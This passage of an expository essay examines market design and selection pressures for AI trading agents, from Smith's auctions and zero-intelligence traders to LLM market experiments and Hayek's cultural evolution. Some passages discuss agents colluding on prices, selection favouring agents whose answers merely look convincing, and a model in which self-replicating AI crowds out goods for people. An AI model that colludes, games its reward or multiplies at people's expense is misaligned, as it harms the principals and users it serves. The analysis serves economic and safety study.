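The remedies differ too. Regulators can look for messages in which agents agree on minimum prices, and a trading platform can refuse to provide private channels. Neither measure would stop agents from matching prices through public listings, which honest buyers need in order to compare offers.

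## Trading rules that work with unintelligent traders

Language-model agents left prices unchanged in a simulated town but haggled readily in Anthropic's office market, so how a market is set up may matter as much as who trades in it. Economists have tested this by changing the traders while keeping the market's rules fixed, and vice versa. Their best-known finding is that traders who name prices at random can achieve nearly all the possible gains from trade, as long as they never trade at a loss.

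### Smith's classroom auctions

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) turned university classes into small markets. In the first experiment, each of 11 buyers got a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each of 11 sellers got a card showing the least they could accept. The amounts in both sets ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer to the whole room, and anyone could accept it. The two who traded then dropped out until the next period, when everybody started again with the same card.

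Supply and demand predict six trades at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first of the five periods, but within three cents of $2.00 in the last three. The typical distance of prices from $2.00 also fell, from 11.8% to 3.5%.

The cards did not guarantee this. Smith pointed out that the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on. All 11 pairs would have traded with no loss or gain. Matching the buyers willing to pay the most with the sellers willing to accept the least produces gains of $7.50. Allocative efficiency is the share of the largest possible gains that traders achieve, so Smith's imaginary pairing has an efficiency of zero.

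In an earlier experiment by the economist Edward Chamberlin, people walked around bargaining in pairs and missed much of the available gain. Smith's traders instead quoted prices to the whole room and could learn from one period to the next. Smith could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium without some of this kind of learning.

### Traders that bid at random

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls testing that belief by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, Sunder taught a course in which business students wrote trading programs. The students wanted to compete against a program from their teacher, so Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code.

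*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared markets of human traders with markets of two kinds of random trading program. Each market had 12 traders, and prices could be any whole number from 1 to 200 (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*).

- An *unconstrained* trader picks any of these prices with equal probability, even one that would cause a loss.
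- A *constrained* trader also picks at random, but a buyer never bids more than the good is worth to it, and a seller never asks less than its cost.

Neither kind of trader remembers anything or looks at the market. When a bid and an ask cross, the trade happens at whichever price was quoted first, and it cancels all other quotes.

The human traders and the constrained programs both achieved about 99% efficiency, while the unconstrained programs achieved less than 90%. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug to explain the result. They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

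### A four-trader auction by hand

A smaller auction shows what the ban on losses does. Two buyers, B80 and B30, value a good at 80 and 30. Two sellers, S20 and S70, have costs of 20 and 70. In the best outcome, B80 buys from S20, for a gain of 60, and the other two don't trade.

In each round, all four traders quote random prices between 0 and 100, within the ban if there is one. The highest bidder trades with the lowest asker if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Suppose the ban applies and the bids are 47 and 12 while the asks are 63 and 88. Nobody trades, because 47 is less than 63. In the next round, B80 bids 58 and S20 asks 41, so they trade. B30 can never bid above 30 and S70 can never ask below 70, so no more trades are possible, and the one trade has produced the full gain of 60.

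Without the ban, trading continues until all four have traded. The total gain is then 80 + 30 − 20 − 70 = 20, no matter who trades with whom. The ban prevents B30 and S70 from trading with each other, but each can still trade with someone else. If B80 buys from S70, B30 can then buy from S20, and the gain is again only 20. This seldom happens, because B30's bids are low and S70's asks are high, so they rarely have the best quote. B80 and S20 make the first trade about 95% of the time, and the average gain is 58.1.

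For comparison, suppose there is no auction. Chance puts the traders into two pairs, and each pair keeps quoting until it trades or cannot.

| Efficiency | Random pairs | Double auction |
|---|---|---|
| Losses allowed | 33% | 33% |
| Losses banned | 67% | 97% |

In this example the auction adds nothing without the ban. With the ban, it recovers most of the gains that random pairing misses.

Sunder reports that in the worst case, where there is one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of traders who should stay out, efficiency can fall to zero if chance decides who gets the good. If the auction rules make bids binding and the highest bid wins, average efficiency is at least 75%, and letting sellers quote prices too raises this minimum to 81%. Little is lost because buyers who value the good very little almost never win it, and those who frequently win it value it nearly as much as the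 best buyer does.

### How far the result holds

The first round of the four-trader auction ends without a trade about 71% of the time. If the auction stopped there, its average efficiency would be only 28%, even with the ban. Random traders therefore need many chances to quote. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all other quotes, so everyone still in the market got to quote again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that this seemingly minor rule supplied those chances.

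In markets of 200 constrained traders, LiCalzi and colleagues found that average efficiency was 91% when each trade wiped out the old quotes, but 50% when quotes stayed in place and each trader could quote only once. Real exchanges keep old orders, but wiping them out only some of the time could work about as well as doing so after every trade. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, LiCalzi and Pellizzari found that learning raises efficiency sharply when traders cannot quote again but slightly lowers it when they can, which suggests that extra chances to quote can make up for a lack of intelligence.

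Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, also dispute that the random traders' prices converge at all. In a typical period the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that learned from which quotes others had accepted. In another of Smith's experiments, the average price rose over six periods from $2.12 to $3.34, close to the predicted $3.40. Traders without memory cannot produce this gradual rise, because they carry nothing over from one period to the next.

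Scattered prices need not reduce efficiency, because the price only divides the gain from a trade between buyer and seller. But they make that division more arbitrary. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that individual profits were further from their equilibrium levels with constrained random traders than with human traders. Scattered prices are also a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to produce more of the good.

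Even the average price can be wrong. As *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) explains, the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that random traders' prices centred on the equilibrium in Gode and Sunder's markets because of the particular supply and demand curves. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50. Random sellers never ask less than 50 and usually ask more, so the average stays above 50 however long they trade. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites later work that disputes the mathematics of Cliff's critique and favours Gode and Sunder, but this example does not depend on it.

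Gjerstad and Shachat's other argument is more damaging to the claim that market structure, rather than traders' intelligence, makes markets efficient. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but most buyers have more money than a single purchase is worth to them. To enforce the ban, the organizers would have to know what the good was worth to each buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban amounts to assuming that traders have the sense to refuse bad deals.

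Sunder replies, in effect, that this takes so little sense that it hardly differs from a budget constraint, but the four-trader auction suggests that Gjerstad and Shachat are right to distinguish the two. If B30 has 100 to spend, a budget constraint allows it to bid 100 for something worth 30, and if S70 is equally careless, efficiency falls from 97% to 33%.

With AI agents, however, a third party could impose the ban. A principal can set a limit for each item, and software can block any bid above it. A total budget would not be enough, because an agent with $500 for ten household items could stay within it and still pay $400 for a $20 lamp.

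### Language models in Smith's market

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's first experiment with AI agents, using the same values for the 11 buyers and 11 sellers. They ran ten markets with each of three models, and each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns. At each turn, the software randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded in that round, and the agent could make an offer. An offer had an effect only if it was better than the best one so far.

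| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Price deviation in round 5 | Efficiency across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Smith's human traders | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |

The smallest model did best, and its efficiency rose steadily towards 0.91. The larger GPT-5.4 usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a $1.00 gap this way takes about 100 offers, a third of the round, so the round ended while agents still had profitable trades to make. Random traders do so well partly because they cannot hold out for a slightly better price.

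But holding out cannot be the only problem, because Gemini agents accepted gaps of about $0.50 and still averaged at most 4.6 of six possible trades after the first round. Struski and colleagues caution that their experiment was not designed to test whether larger models trade worse.

These results are not directly comparable with Gode and Sunder's, because their constrained random traders could not quote a losing price. The agents in this market could, although their instructions forbade it. Running constrained random traders under the same 300-turn limit would show how much of the shortfall came from the models.

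The comparison with Smith's human traders is also imperfect because the two groups got different instructions. Smith told people to prefer trading at the price on their card to not trading, and he called for final bids before closing the market. The AI agents were told to maximize profit, and a trade at an agent's limit earns no more than not trading. They were also told that there was a cap on orders, but not what it was. A clear deadline and a stated preference for trading might narrow the gap between the agents' results and those of Smith's traders. Until somebody tests this, high prices among such agents are weaker evidence of collusion than they would be among people.

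### The same agents under different rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the agents the same and changed the rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 120, from three trades with gains of 70, 45 and 5. The market prevented losses by lowering any bid above the buyer's value and raising any ask below the seller's cost.

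In a *call market*, everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In Chupilkin's double auction, agents arrived one at a time and could accept an offer or make one. In bilateral bargaining, buyers and sellers were paired at random, each side made one proposal, and they traded if the proposals overlapped.

| Efficiency | All four models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
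|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Double auction | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The double auction gave each agent only one turn per period, which is the condition under which LiCalzi and colleagues' random traders also did badly. The call market needs no second chances because it collects all the offers before matching any. Gode and Sunder's work had suggested that collecting offers would raise efficiency, at the cost of finding prices more slowly. (Economists have also proposed such batches as a remedy for markets that move too fast.)

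Random pairing limits the gains from bargaining. If every agent had proposed exactly its own value or cost, the average gain would have been 101.25, an efficiency of 84%. Gemini came close to this maximum. Across the four models, random pairing caused about 16 of the 44 percentage points of lost efficiency, and proposals that failed to overlap caused the other 28.

No rule was best for every model. Gemini was perfect in the call market and poor in the double auction, while Claude did better in the double auction. Anyone choosing rules for a mixed population would therefore have to test them on the agents likely to trade under them, and retest them when the models change.

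The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Chupilkin tested two more markets, in which one side posted fixed prices and the other chose among them. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3% when buyers did. Efficiency was about 66% in both markets, so a regulator looking only at efficiency would miss this difference.

Rules can also be too complicated for the agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examined procedures that assign people to places according to their stated preferences. Agents behaved more as the designers intended when honesty was the best strategy, and some failed to understand the more complex procedures.

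### When nobody supplies money

All these markets came with money and a way to trade. Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could do without them. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round.

Barter requires finding someone who has what you want and wants what you have. Suppose eight agents each want a different one of the others' goods, matched at random. The chance is only one in eight that an agent wants the good of the same agent who wants theirs. Otherwise, the agent has to arrange a chain of trades. Barter worked between two agents, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half got what they wanted.

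Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and agents never used the IOUs as money, although the models could explain in conversation why money would be useful. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange where agents could bid with money, every agent succeeded.

In the eight-agent run Imas and Krishnan describe, prices stayed fixed and the exchange worked without friction, so its success does not show that agents can find the right prices. The agents' failure to invent money suggests that knowing what an institution is for is not enough for a group of agents to create it, though it is weak evidence about what agents might do with much longer to experiment.

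### What rules can and cannot replace

Good trading rules can do much of what would otherwise require intelligent traders. In a double auction, random traders with no strategy, no memory of past trades and no knowledge of supply and demand still achieve most of the possible gains from trade if they have enough chances to quote. A call market can also remove the need for agents to decide when to trade, and an exchange can remove the need to search for a partner.

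Rules cannot make an agent willing to trade, as GPT-5.4's penny increments showed. How well they work also depends on what agents reveal. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that repeated double auctions lead towards competitive equilibria under general conditions, but only if traders bid the prices at which they are indifferent between trading and not trading.

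Rules also cannot provide knowledge of what the good is worth to the principal. Suppose B30's delegate wrongly believes that its principal values the good at 90. The ban on losses now lets it bid up to 90, so both buyers and both sellers can trade. By the values the delegates use, the total gain is 90 + 80 − 20 − 70 = 80, the largest possible, and the market appears 100% efficient. The real gain is 20 out of a possible 60, the same as with no ban. The auctioneer cannot detect the mistake, because every bid is within its stated limit. Only the principal can detect it, by noticing that the purchase was not worth the price.

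## Selection by profit and loss

A principal who notices a bad purchase can stop using the agent that made it, and a business that loses enough customers closes. Many economists have defended markets by arguing that the people who run firms need not be wise, because foolish ventures lose money and disappear, which frees their workers and equipment for better ones. This argument assumes that losses fall on whoever caused them and that profits go to ventures that serve people, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

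### Better than the competition

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the stations moved to another road, some stranded travellers could start again, and the traffic would change although nobody had changed their route. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour gain an advantage. The average surviving firm then uses less labour, even if no manager responded to the higher wages.

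Long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume surviving firms maximize profits, since firms that fail to do so tend to lose resources. Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm needs only to make a profit, which it can do by being better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If every other bakery wastes a third of its flour, one that wastes a quarter will prosper. Competition can remove the remaining waste only if somebody tries a less wasteful method.

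In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model, firms grow by reinvesting their profits, and those that maximize profits eventually dominate. But the model holds prices fixed, and Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley describe their own later model, in which the growth of some firms changes the prices that all of them face. Inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. Blume and Easley also report Dutta and Radner's finding that firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends pay out so much that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them, while more cautious firms may survive.

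### Two bettors and a coin

Economists have proved more about selection among investors than among firms. A betting game shows how selection among investors works. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. Bettor A believes this, but Bettor B thinks the chance is 50%. Each starts with $100 and bets all their money every round, dividing it between heads and tails according to the chance they give each. They then split the pool in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

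In the first round, A puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and B puts $50 on each. If the coin lands heads, A gets 60/110 of the $200 pool, or $109.09, and B gets $90.91. A's wealth relative to B's is then 1.2 times what it was. Tails would have multiplied it by 0.8. The average growth rate is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201.

A's relative wealth therefore grows about 2% a round and doubles in about 34 rounds. The share of the pool staked on heads works like a market price. It starts at 55% and approaches 60% as A gets richer, so the price becomes accurate even though B never learns.

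This takes time, and luck can hide it at first. After 100 rounds, B still has an 18% chance of being richer than A, but after 1,000 rounds the chance is below 0.1%. AI agents that trade thousands of times a day could get through these rounds quickly, but a developer who replaces the model every few months restarts the contest each time.

Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) prove general versions of this result. Both assume that markets are complete, so people can bet on every possible event, and that total resources stay within fixed bounds. Among equally patient people, wealth then flows to those with the most accurate beliefs.

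Patience matters because people who spend less have more left to invest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a *survival index*,

ln *β* − *I*,

where *β* measures patience and *I* measures how far a person's beliefs are from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses practically everything. In the betting game, *β* is the share of wealth a player keeps for the next round, and *I* is 0 for A and 0.0201 for B. Suppose A spends 4% of their wealth each round and B spends 1%. A's index is then −0.041 and B's is −0.030, so B ends up with nearly all the money and the price settles at the wrong value of 50%. An AI agent that could own money would have no food or rent to pay for, so it might outlast people who forecast better than it did.

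Selection can also make a correct price wrong. Suppose the true probability is 60%, and two equally rich bettors believe 50% and 70%. Their errors cancel, so the price is exactly 60%. But 50% is slightly closer to the truth by the measure that determines who gains wealth, so money gradually moves to that bettor and the price drifts down to 50%. The drift is very slow, because the ratio of their wealth takes about 280 rounds to double. Massari shows in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that if people also learn from prices, the market can stay more accurate than its best member.

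Even when selection improves prices, it does so by ruining people whose forecasts are wrong. Ruin may be acceptable for a firm with many investors, but it is much worse for a household that loses its savings because an AI agent bet them on a mistaken forecast. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare markets when people's beliefs differ, and uses it to defend some limits on what people can trade.

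### How mistaken investors survive

When markets are incomplete, mistaken people may also win. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two investors start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset, which doubles in value every period. One knows this, and the other, an optimist, thinks it triples. Given their preferences, the first saves a quarter of their wealth each period, while the optimist saves three-eighths because they expect a better return. The optimist's relative wealth therefore grows by half every period, and after ten periods the optimist is about 58 times as rich. The optimist would lose if the better-informed investor could bet that the asset will not triple, but no such bet is available.

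The best-known survivors of this sort are *noise traders*, who mistake irrelevant information for news about what an asset is worth. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) showed that they can keep prices wrong because nobody can predict what they will believe next. An informed trader who bets against an overpriced share may lose money if it becomes more overpriced before it falls. Noise traders may even earn higher average returns, because they carry more of the risk they create. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) argued that noise traders can eventually hold most of the wealth.

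Blume and Easley object that noise traders' own trades do not affect prices in the second model, so nobody can profit from their mistakes. They also dispute the argument that noise traders can thrive as a group while most of them fail individually. Suppose 1,000 reckless bettors stake everything on heads every round with a bookmaker who pays double, and the coin again lands heads 60% of the time, independently for each bettor. After ten rounds, about six of them have any money left, each with 1,024 times their original stake, and the group's average wealth is about six times its original level. Careful bettors who split their money 60–40 between heads and tails would average only about 1.5 times their original wealth. But after 20 rounds, there is a 96% chance that all 1,000 reckless bettors are broke.

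Blume and Easley are right about the long run for any fixed group, but new AI agents can keep entering the market. Someone could launch 1,000 reckless agents every day and advertise the few with spectacular records. New customers' money would replace what earlier customers lost, so the strategy could continue even though hardly any of the agents lasted.

### Who pays for an AI agent's losses

Friedman noted that an unprofitable business can continue "only by the addition of resources from the outside". AI agents generally depend on outside resources all the time. The principal supplies the money they spend, and the developer usually decides whether they keep running. A shop that overpays its suppliers runs out of its owner's money and closes, whereas a shopping agent that spends too much of its principal's money disappears only if enough principals notice and leave, and the developer responds.

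The process can fail at the first step if users cannot tell which agent serves them better. In Anthropic's office market, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse deals but did not seem to notice. Suppose one agent finds purchases that are $10 a month worse than a rival's, and sellers pay its developer $3 a month in commission. If users cannot see the difference, the developer of the worse agent makes more money and can spend it on attracting more users. Profit and loss would then select for commissions. They are a more reliable test when a principal can easily measure results, as a firm can by checking the balance of an account that an agent trades with.

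Investors can also suspend the profit-and-loss test by paying part of the cost. Suppose an agent costs 10 per task and the result is worth 8 to the user. The developer charges 6, and its investors cover the loss. A rival's agent does the same task at a cost of 7 and a price of 7.50. Users gain 2 from the subsidized agent and 0.50 from the rival, so they choose the subsidized one. Each task it performs destroys 2 of value, whereas the rival would have created 1.

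The investors still bear the loss. Blume and Easley (2007) point out that when investors misjudge a firm, its survival depends on whether those investors run out of money. If the subsidized agent's costs soon fall below 7, the investors may have been right, and a market that never funded products that lose money at first would miss many good ones. But if the investors were wrong, the better rival may have closed by the time they give up. While the subsidy lasts, the agent's popularity is poor evidence that it is worth what it costs.

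### Machines that make more machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens if the wrong quality brings success and buyers cannot see it. As Hadfield and Koh summarize the model, AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster, and people cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Since other allocations would leave people with something to consume, the first welfare theorem fails.

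A simplified version without prices shows the mechanism. Suppose there is room for 1,000 machines, and each wears out after one round. A useful machine makes 10 units of goods and one copy of itself, while a self-promoting machine makes two copies of itself and no goods. Buyers, who cannot tell the copies apart, fill the 1,000 places from those on offer.

| Round | Useful machines | Self-promoting machines | Goods produced |
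|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999 | 1 | 9,990 |
| After 10 rounds | about 494 | about 506 | about 4,940 |
| After 20 rounds | about 1 | about 999 | about 10 |

An inspection that catches more than half of the self-promoting copies would stop this particular takeover, but missing one in ten would be enough for it to fail against a machine that made more than ten copies. This may help explain why Ely and Szentes find that anything less than perfect transparency is dangerous.

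Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests two ways to weaken the result. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so a large population of machines can grow as cheaply as a small one. If costs rose with numbers, it would be harder for the machines to keep multiplying. The model also limits the kinds of contract people can use. If buyers paid only for goods delivered, a self-promoting machine would earn nothing. The second point seems more important for AI agents, because customers can often pay by results when they can check them. The model is most worrying for services whose value is hard to verify, and least relevant to present systems whose developers decide how many copies to run.

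### An economy with a fixed reward

Selection among AI agents can also improve their work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small economy of language-model agents, each limited to part of a task. At every step, the agents whose conditions for acting are met bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward.

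Suppose a planner, an executor and a checker bid 2, 5 and 7, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 7, and the checker pays 7 and receives 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 7 while the others keep their gains. But if repeated failures bankrupt the checker and nobody replaces it, the executor becomes the last to act and takes the losses, so losses eventually reach the agents that caused them.

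Agents also pay rent. When an agent's wealth becomes negative, the system replaces it with an altered copy of a rich agent or a corrected version of a bankrupt one. Because selection can work only on methods somebody has tried, a newcomer bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it is eligible to act, which guarantees it at least one trial.

On a set of financial research questions, the economy outperformed a single agent with access to every tool, and Qi and colleagues tested which parts mattered:

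| System | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Economy without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Economy without copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Economy without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing either source of new agents hurt results more than removing the auctions, so the gain seems to have come more from replacing agents than from having them bid. When Qi and colleagues introduced an agent with access to every tool, it multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy while the specialists spread.

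The results in mathematics were weaker. Agents built on a small Llama model began at 15.9%. After training, their runs averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single agent that could attempt whole problems, though their best run reached 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues set the reward themselves, and in mathematics they could check the agents' work against known answers. Their theoretical analysis shows that an agent whose bids exceed the value of its work eventually goes bankrupt, but that value includes whatever the reward pays for. If the reward had gone to answers that merely looked convincing, bankruptcy would have selected for agents that produce such answers. Bankruptcy also does not reliably break up cartels. Qi and colleagues note that colluding agents can survive as long as the group takes in at least as much as it pays out, and may even form a monopoly.

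### Who sets the payoff

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competitive pressure will favour AI systems with undesirable traits. *The Selfish Machine* replies that this need not happen while people choose which systems to copy, because they can select for docility and obedience, as breeders of domestic animals have done. It agrees that AI systems that reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous. Boudry's later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes the same distinction and stresses that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction.

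The comparison with breeding is helpful, but the breeder of an AI agent is usually a company that needs revenue. Selection serves whoever sets the payoff, who may not be the person using the agent. Users can set the payoff only if they can tell good service from bad and pay accordingly.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calculates how well people would have to do this. In its model, an aligned AI system, one that acts as people want, bears a cost *c* that a self-directed system avoids. People's rewards give the aligned system an expected advantage of *rB*, where *B* is the size of the reward, *r* = 2*s* − 1, and *s* measures how well people aim their rewards. If *s* is 0.5, both kinds of system get the same expected reward, so the aligned one is worse off by *c*. If *B* is 10 and *c* is 3, the advantage is greater than the cost when *s* is above 0.65.

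Alignment can survive even if it gives systems no net advantage in ordinary times, because people also help restore systems after a disaster. As in the betting game, selection in the model favours the highest expected logarithm of growth, so a line of systems that risks being wiped out is at a severe disadvantage. If people restore only aligned systems and no system can restore itself, the first disaster eliminates any entirely self-directed line. Alignment's advantage shrinks if people restore self-directed systems too, and as AI systems become able to recover without human help.

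## Slow evolution of rules

Selection can act on a society's rules as well as on its firms. Hayek argued that people never chose property, honesty and contract for their effects. Groups adopted such rules for other reasons or by accident, and the rules spread because the groups that followed them grew. If so, these rules have survived centuries of selection. AI agents can adopt and drop rules within days, so it matters how much this selection depended on being slow.

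### Hayek's claim as four premises

Hayek made the argument most fully in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). Many rules of trade go against feelings that served people well in small bands, such as loyalty to companions and suspicion of strangers. *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, 2000) explains that, in Hayek's view, people often disliked these rules and seldom understood what they did. The rules therefore could not have lasted because people liked or understood them. Hayek attributed their survival to "the comparative increase of population and wealth" among the groups that kept them.

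The argument has four premises:

1. **Variation.** Different groups follow different rules.
2. **Transmission.** People learn their group's rules and pass them on fairly accurately.
3. **Differences in success.** Some rules make a group richer or more populous, and other groups then copy it, join it or give way to it.
4. **Time.** A rule stays in force long enough for its effects to show in the group's fortunes.

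Critics have mostly not disputed transmission, since people plainly learn rules by imitation, but they have attacked the other three premises. The four premises also don't imply that surviving rules are good for people. Caldwell cites a passage in *The Constitution of Liberty* where Hayek acknowledges that social evolution does not guarantee people more satisfaction than they had before.

### Free riders in a successful group

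Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, objected that a rule can benefit a group and still disadvantage each person who follows it. For example, two villages might have 100 people each. Everyone receives a payoff of 10 times the share of their village that follows a helpful rule, and each person who follows it loses 2.

| | Follower gets | Rule-breaker gets |
|---|---|---|
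| Village with 90 followers | 7 | 9 |
| Village with 10 followers | −1 | 1 |

The first village is much richer, but rule-breakers do better than followers in both. If people copy whoever does best nearby, the rule disappears from both villages.

Zywicki (2000), in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?*, replies with an argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Across both villages, followers average 6.2 and rule-breakers 1.8, because most followers live among other followers. The rule can therefore spread overall if the first village founds new villages, or others copy it, before free riders take over. Zywicki concludes that group selection needs a large enough benefit, a way for the rule to reach new groups and some control over free riders. Evidence is needed to tell whether a real case meets these requirements.

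Poultry breeding shows that selecting groups can work where selecting individuals fails. A hen may lay the most eggs in her cage because she bullies the others into laying fewer, so breeding from the best individual layers can produce bullies. When researchers instead bred from the most productive cages, Zywicki reports, annual egg production rose 160% in six generations and the hens became less aggressive. But the researchers kept the cages separate and chose which ones to breed from, and nobody did either for human societies.

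### What keeps groups different

Migration and imitation tend to make groups alike, which would leave nothing to select between. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) argues that conformity and punishment prevent this. Conformists adopt the majority's practice more often than they would by copying people at random, so newcomers soon behave like everyone else. Punishment changes the payoffs. In the first village, a fine of 3 would leave rule-breakers with 6 and rule-followers with 7. Someone must also be willing to impose the fine, which is perhaps why the Swiss village of Törbel let its official keep half.

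Conformity may be the weaker of the two. In Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, people copy others but also share a slight leaning towards one practice, as they might if evolution had given them all the same bias. If that leaning closes 5% of the remaining distance each generation, two groups that begin 40 points apart will be only about 3 points apart after 50 generations. When people also copy whoever does well, the group settles at

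(*au*ₛ + *bu*ₚ)/(*a* + *b*),

where *u*ₛ is the most successful practice, *u*ₚ is the one people lean towards, and *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two pulls. The formula doesn't contain the group's starting point, so its history has no lasting effect. History does matter when people reward those who follow the local norm or punish those who don't. *Why humans might help strangers* adds that in some models conformity even makes it harder for helping to evolve.

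There is some field evidence that groups compete as the theory requires. Richerson and colleagues describe wars between clans in Highland New Guinea that fairly often ended with a clan breaking up. Most of the losers survived and joined other clans, so their genes lived on, but their clan's separate customs could disappear. The records contain little information about which customs helped the winners, but Joseph Soltis analysed them with Boyd and Richerson in 1995 and estimated that a helpful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Richerson uses a model in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* to show that groups that copy their neighbours could change much faster.

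### Rules that survive without being good

Punishment helps Hayek's argument by keeping groups different, but it can preserve bad rules as easily as good ones. With the same fine of 3, the villagers would also keep following a rule that cost them 2 and benefited nobody.

Competition between groups would remove such rules only if harmful rules made groups lose. The best-documented case that Richerson and colleagues offer is the expansion of the Nuer, cattle herders in southern Sudan, at the expense of their neighbours the Dinka. Nuer customs about marriage payments supported larger tribes, which could raise more fighters. This is good evidence for the third premise, but the customs spread because they helped the Nuer take land from the Dinka. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* goes further and disputes that market morality makes groups more successful at all.

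The economist Robert Sugden, in *The Evolution of the Market*, doubts that selection acts on groups. A rule survives if each person does well by following it when others do, whatever its effect on the group. Sugden imagines a self-sufficient fishing people whose neighbours offer to trade. Those who accept first do better, so the others imitate them, and trade spreads even if the extra fishing eventually wipes out the fish. Sugden compares such rules to deadly viruses, which also spread successfully through human populations.

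A convention can be inefficient even if it harms no outsiders. Suppose two traders who offer each other credit earn 10 each, but a trader who offers credit to a cash-only trader earns nothing. A cash-only trader earns 8 with another cash-only trader and 7 with one who offers credit. Offering credit is then worthwhile only if more than 73% of traders do it, so a market that starts with cash is likely to stay with it. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 that if people occasionally choose at random, a population will spend most of its time at the convention that is harder to leave, which here is cash, even though all traders would earn more if everyone offered credit.

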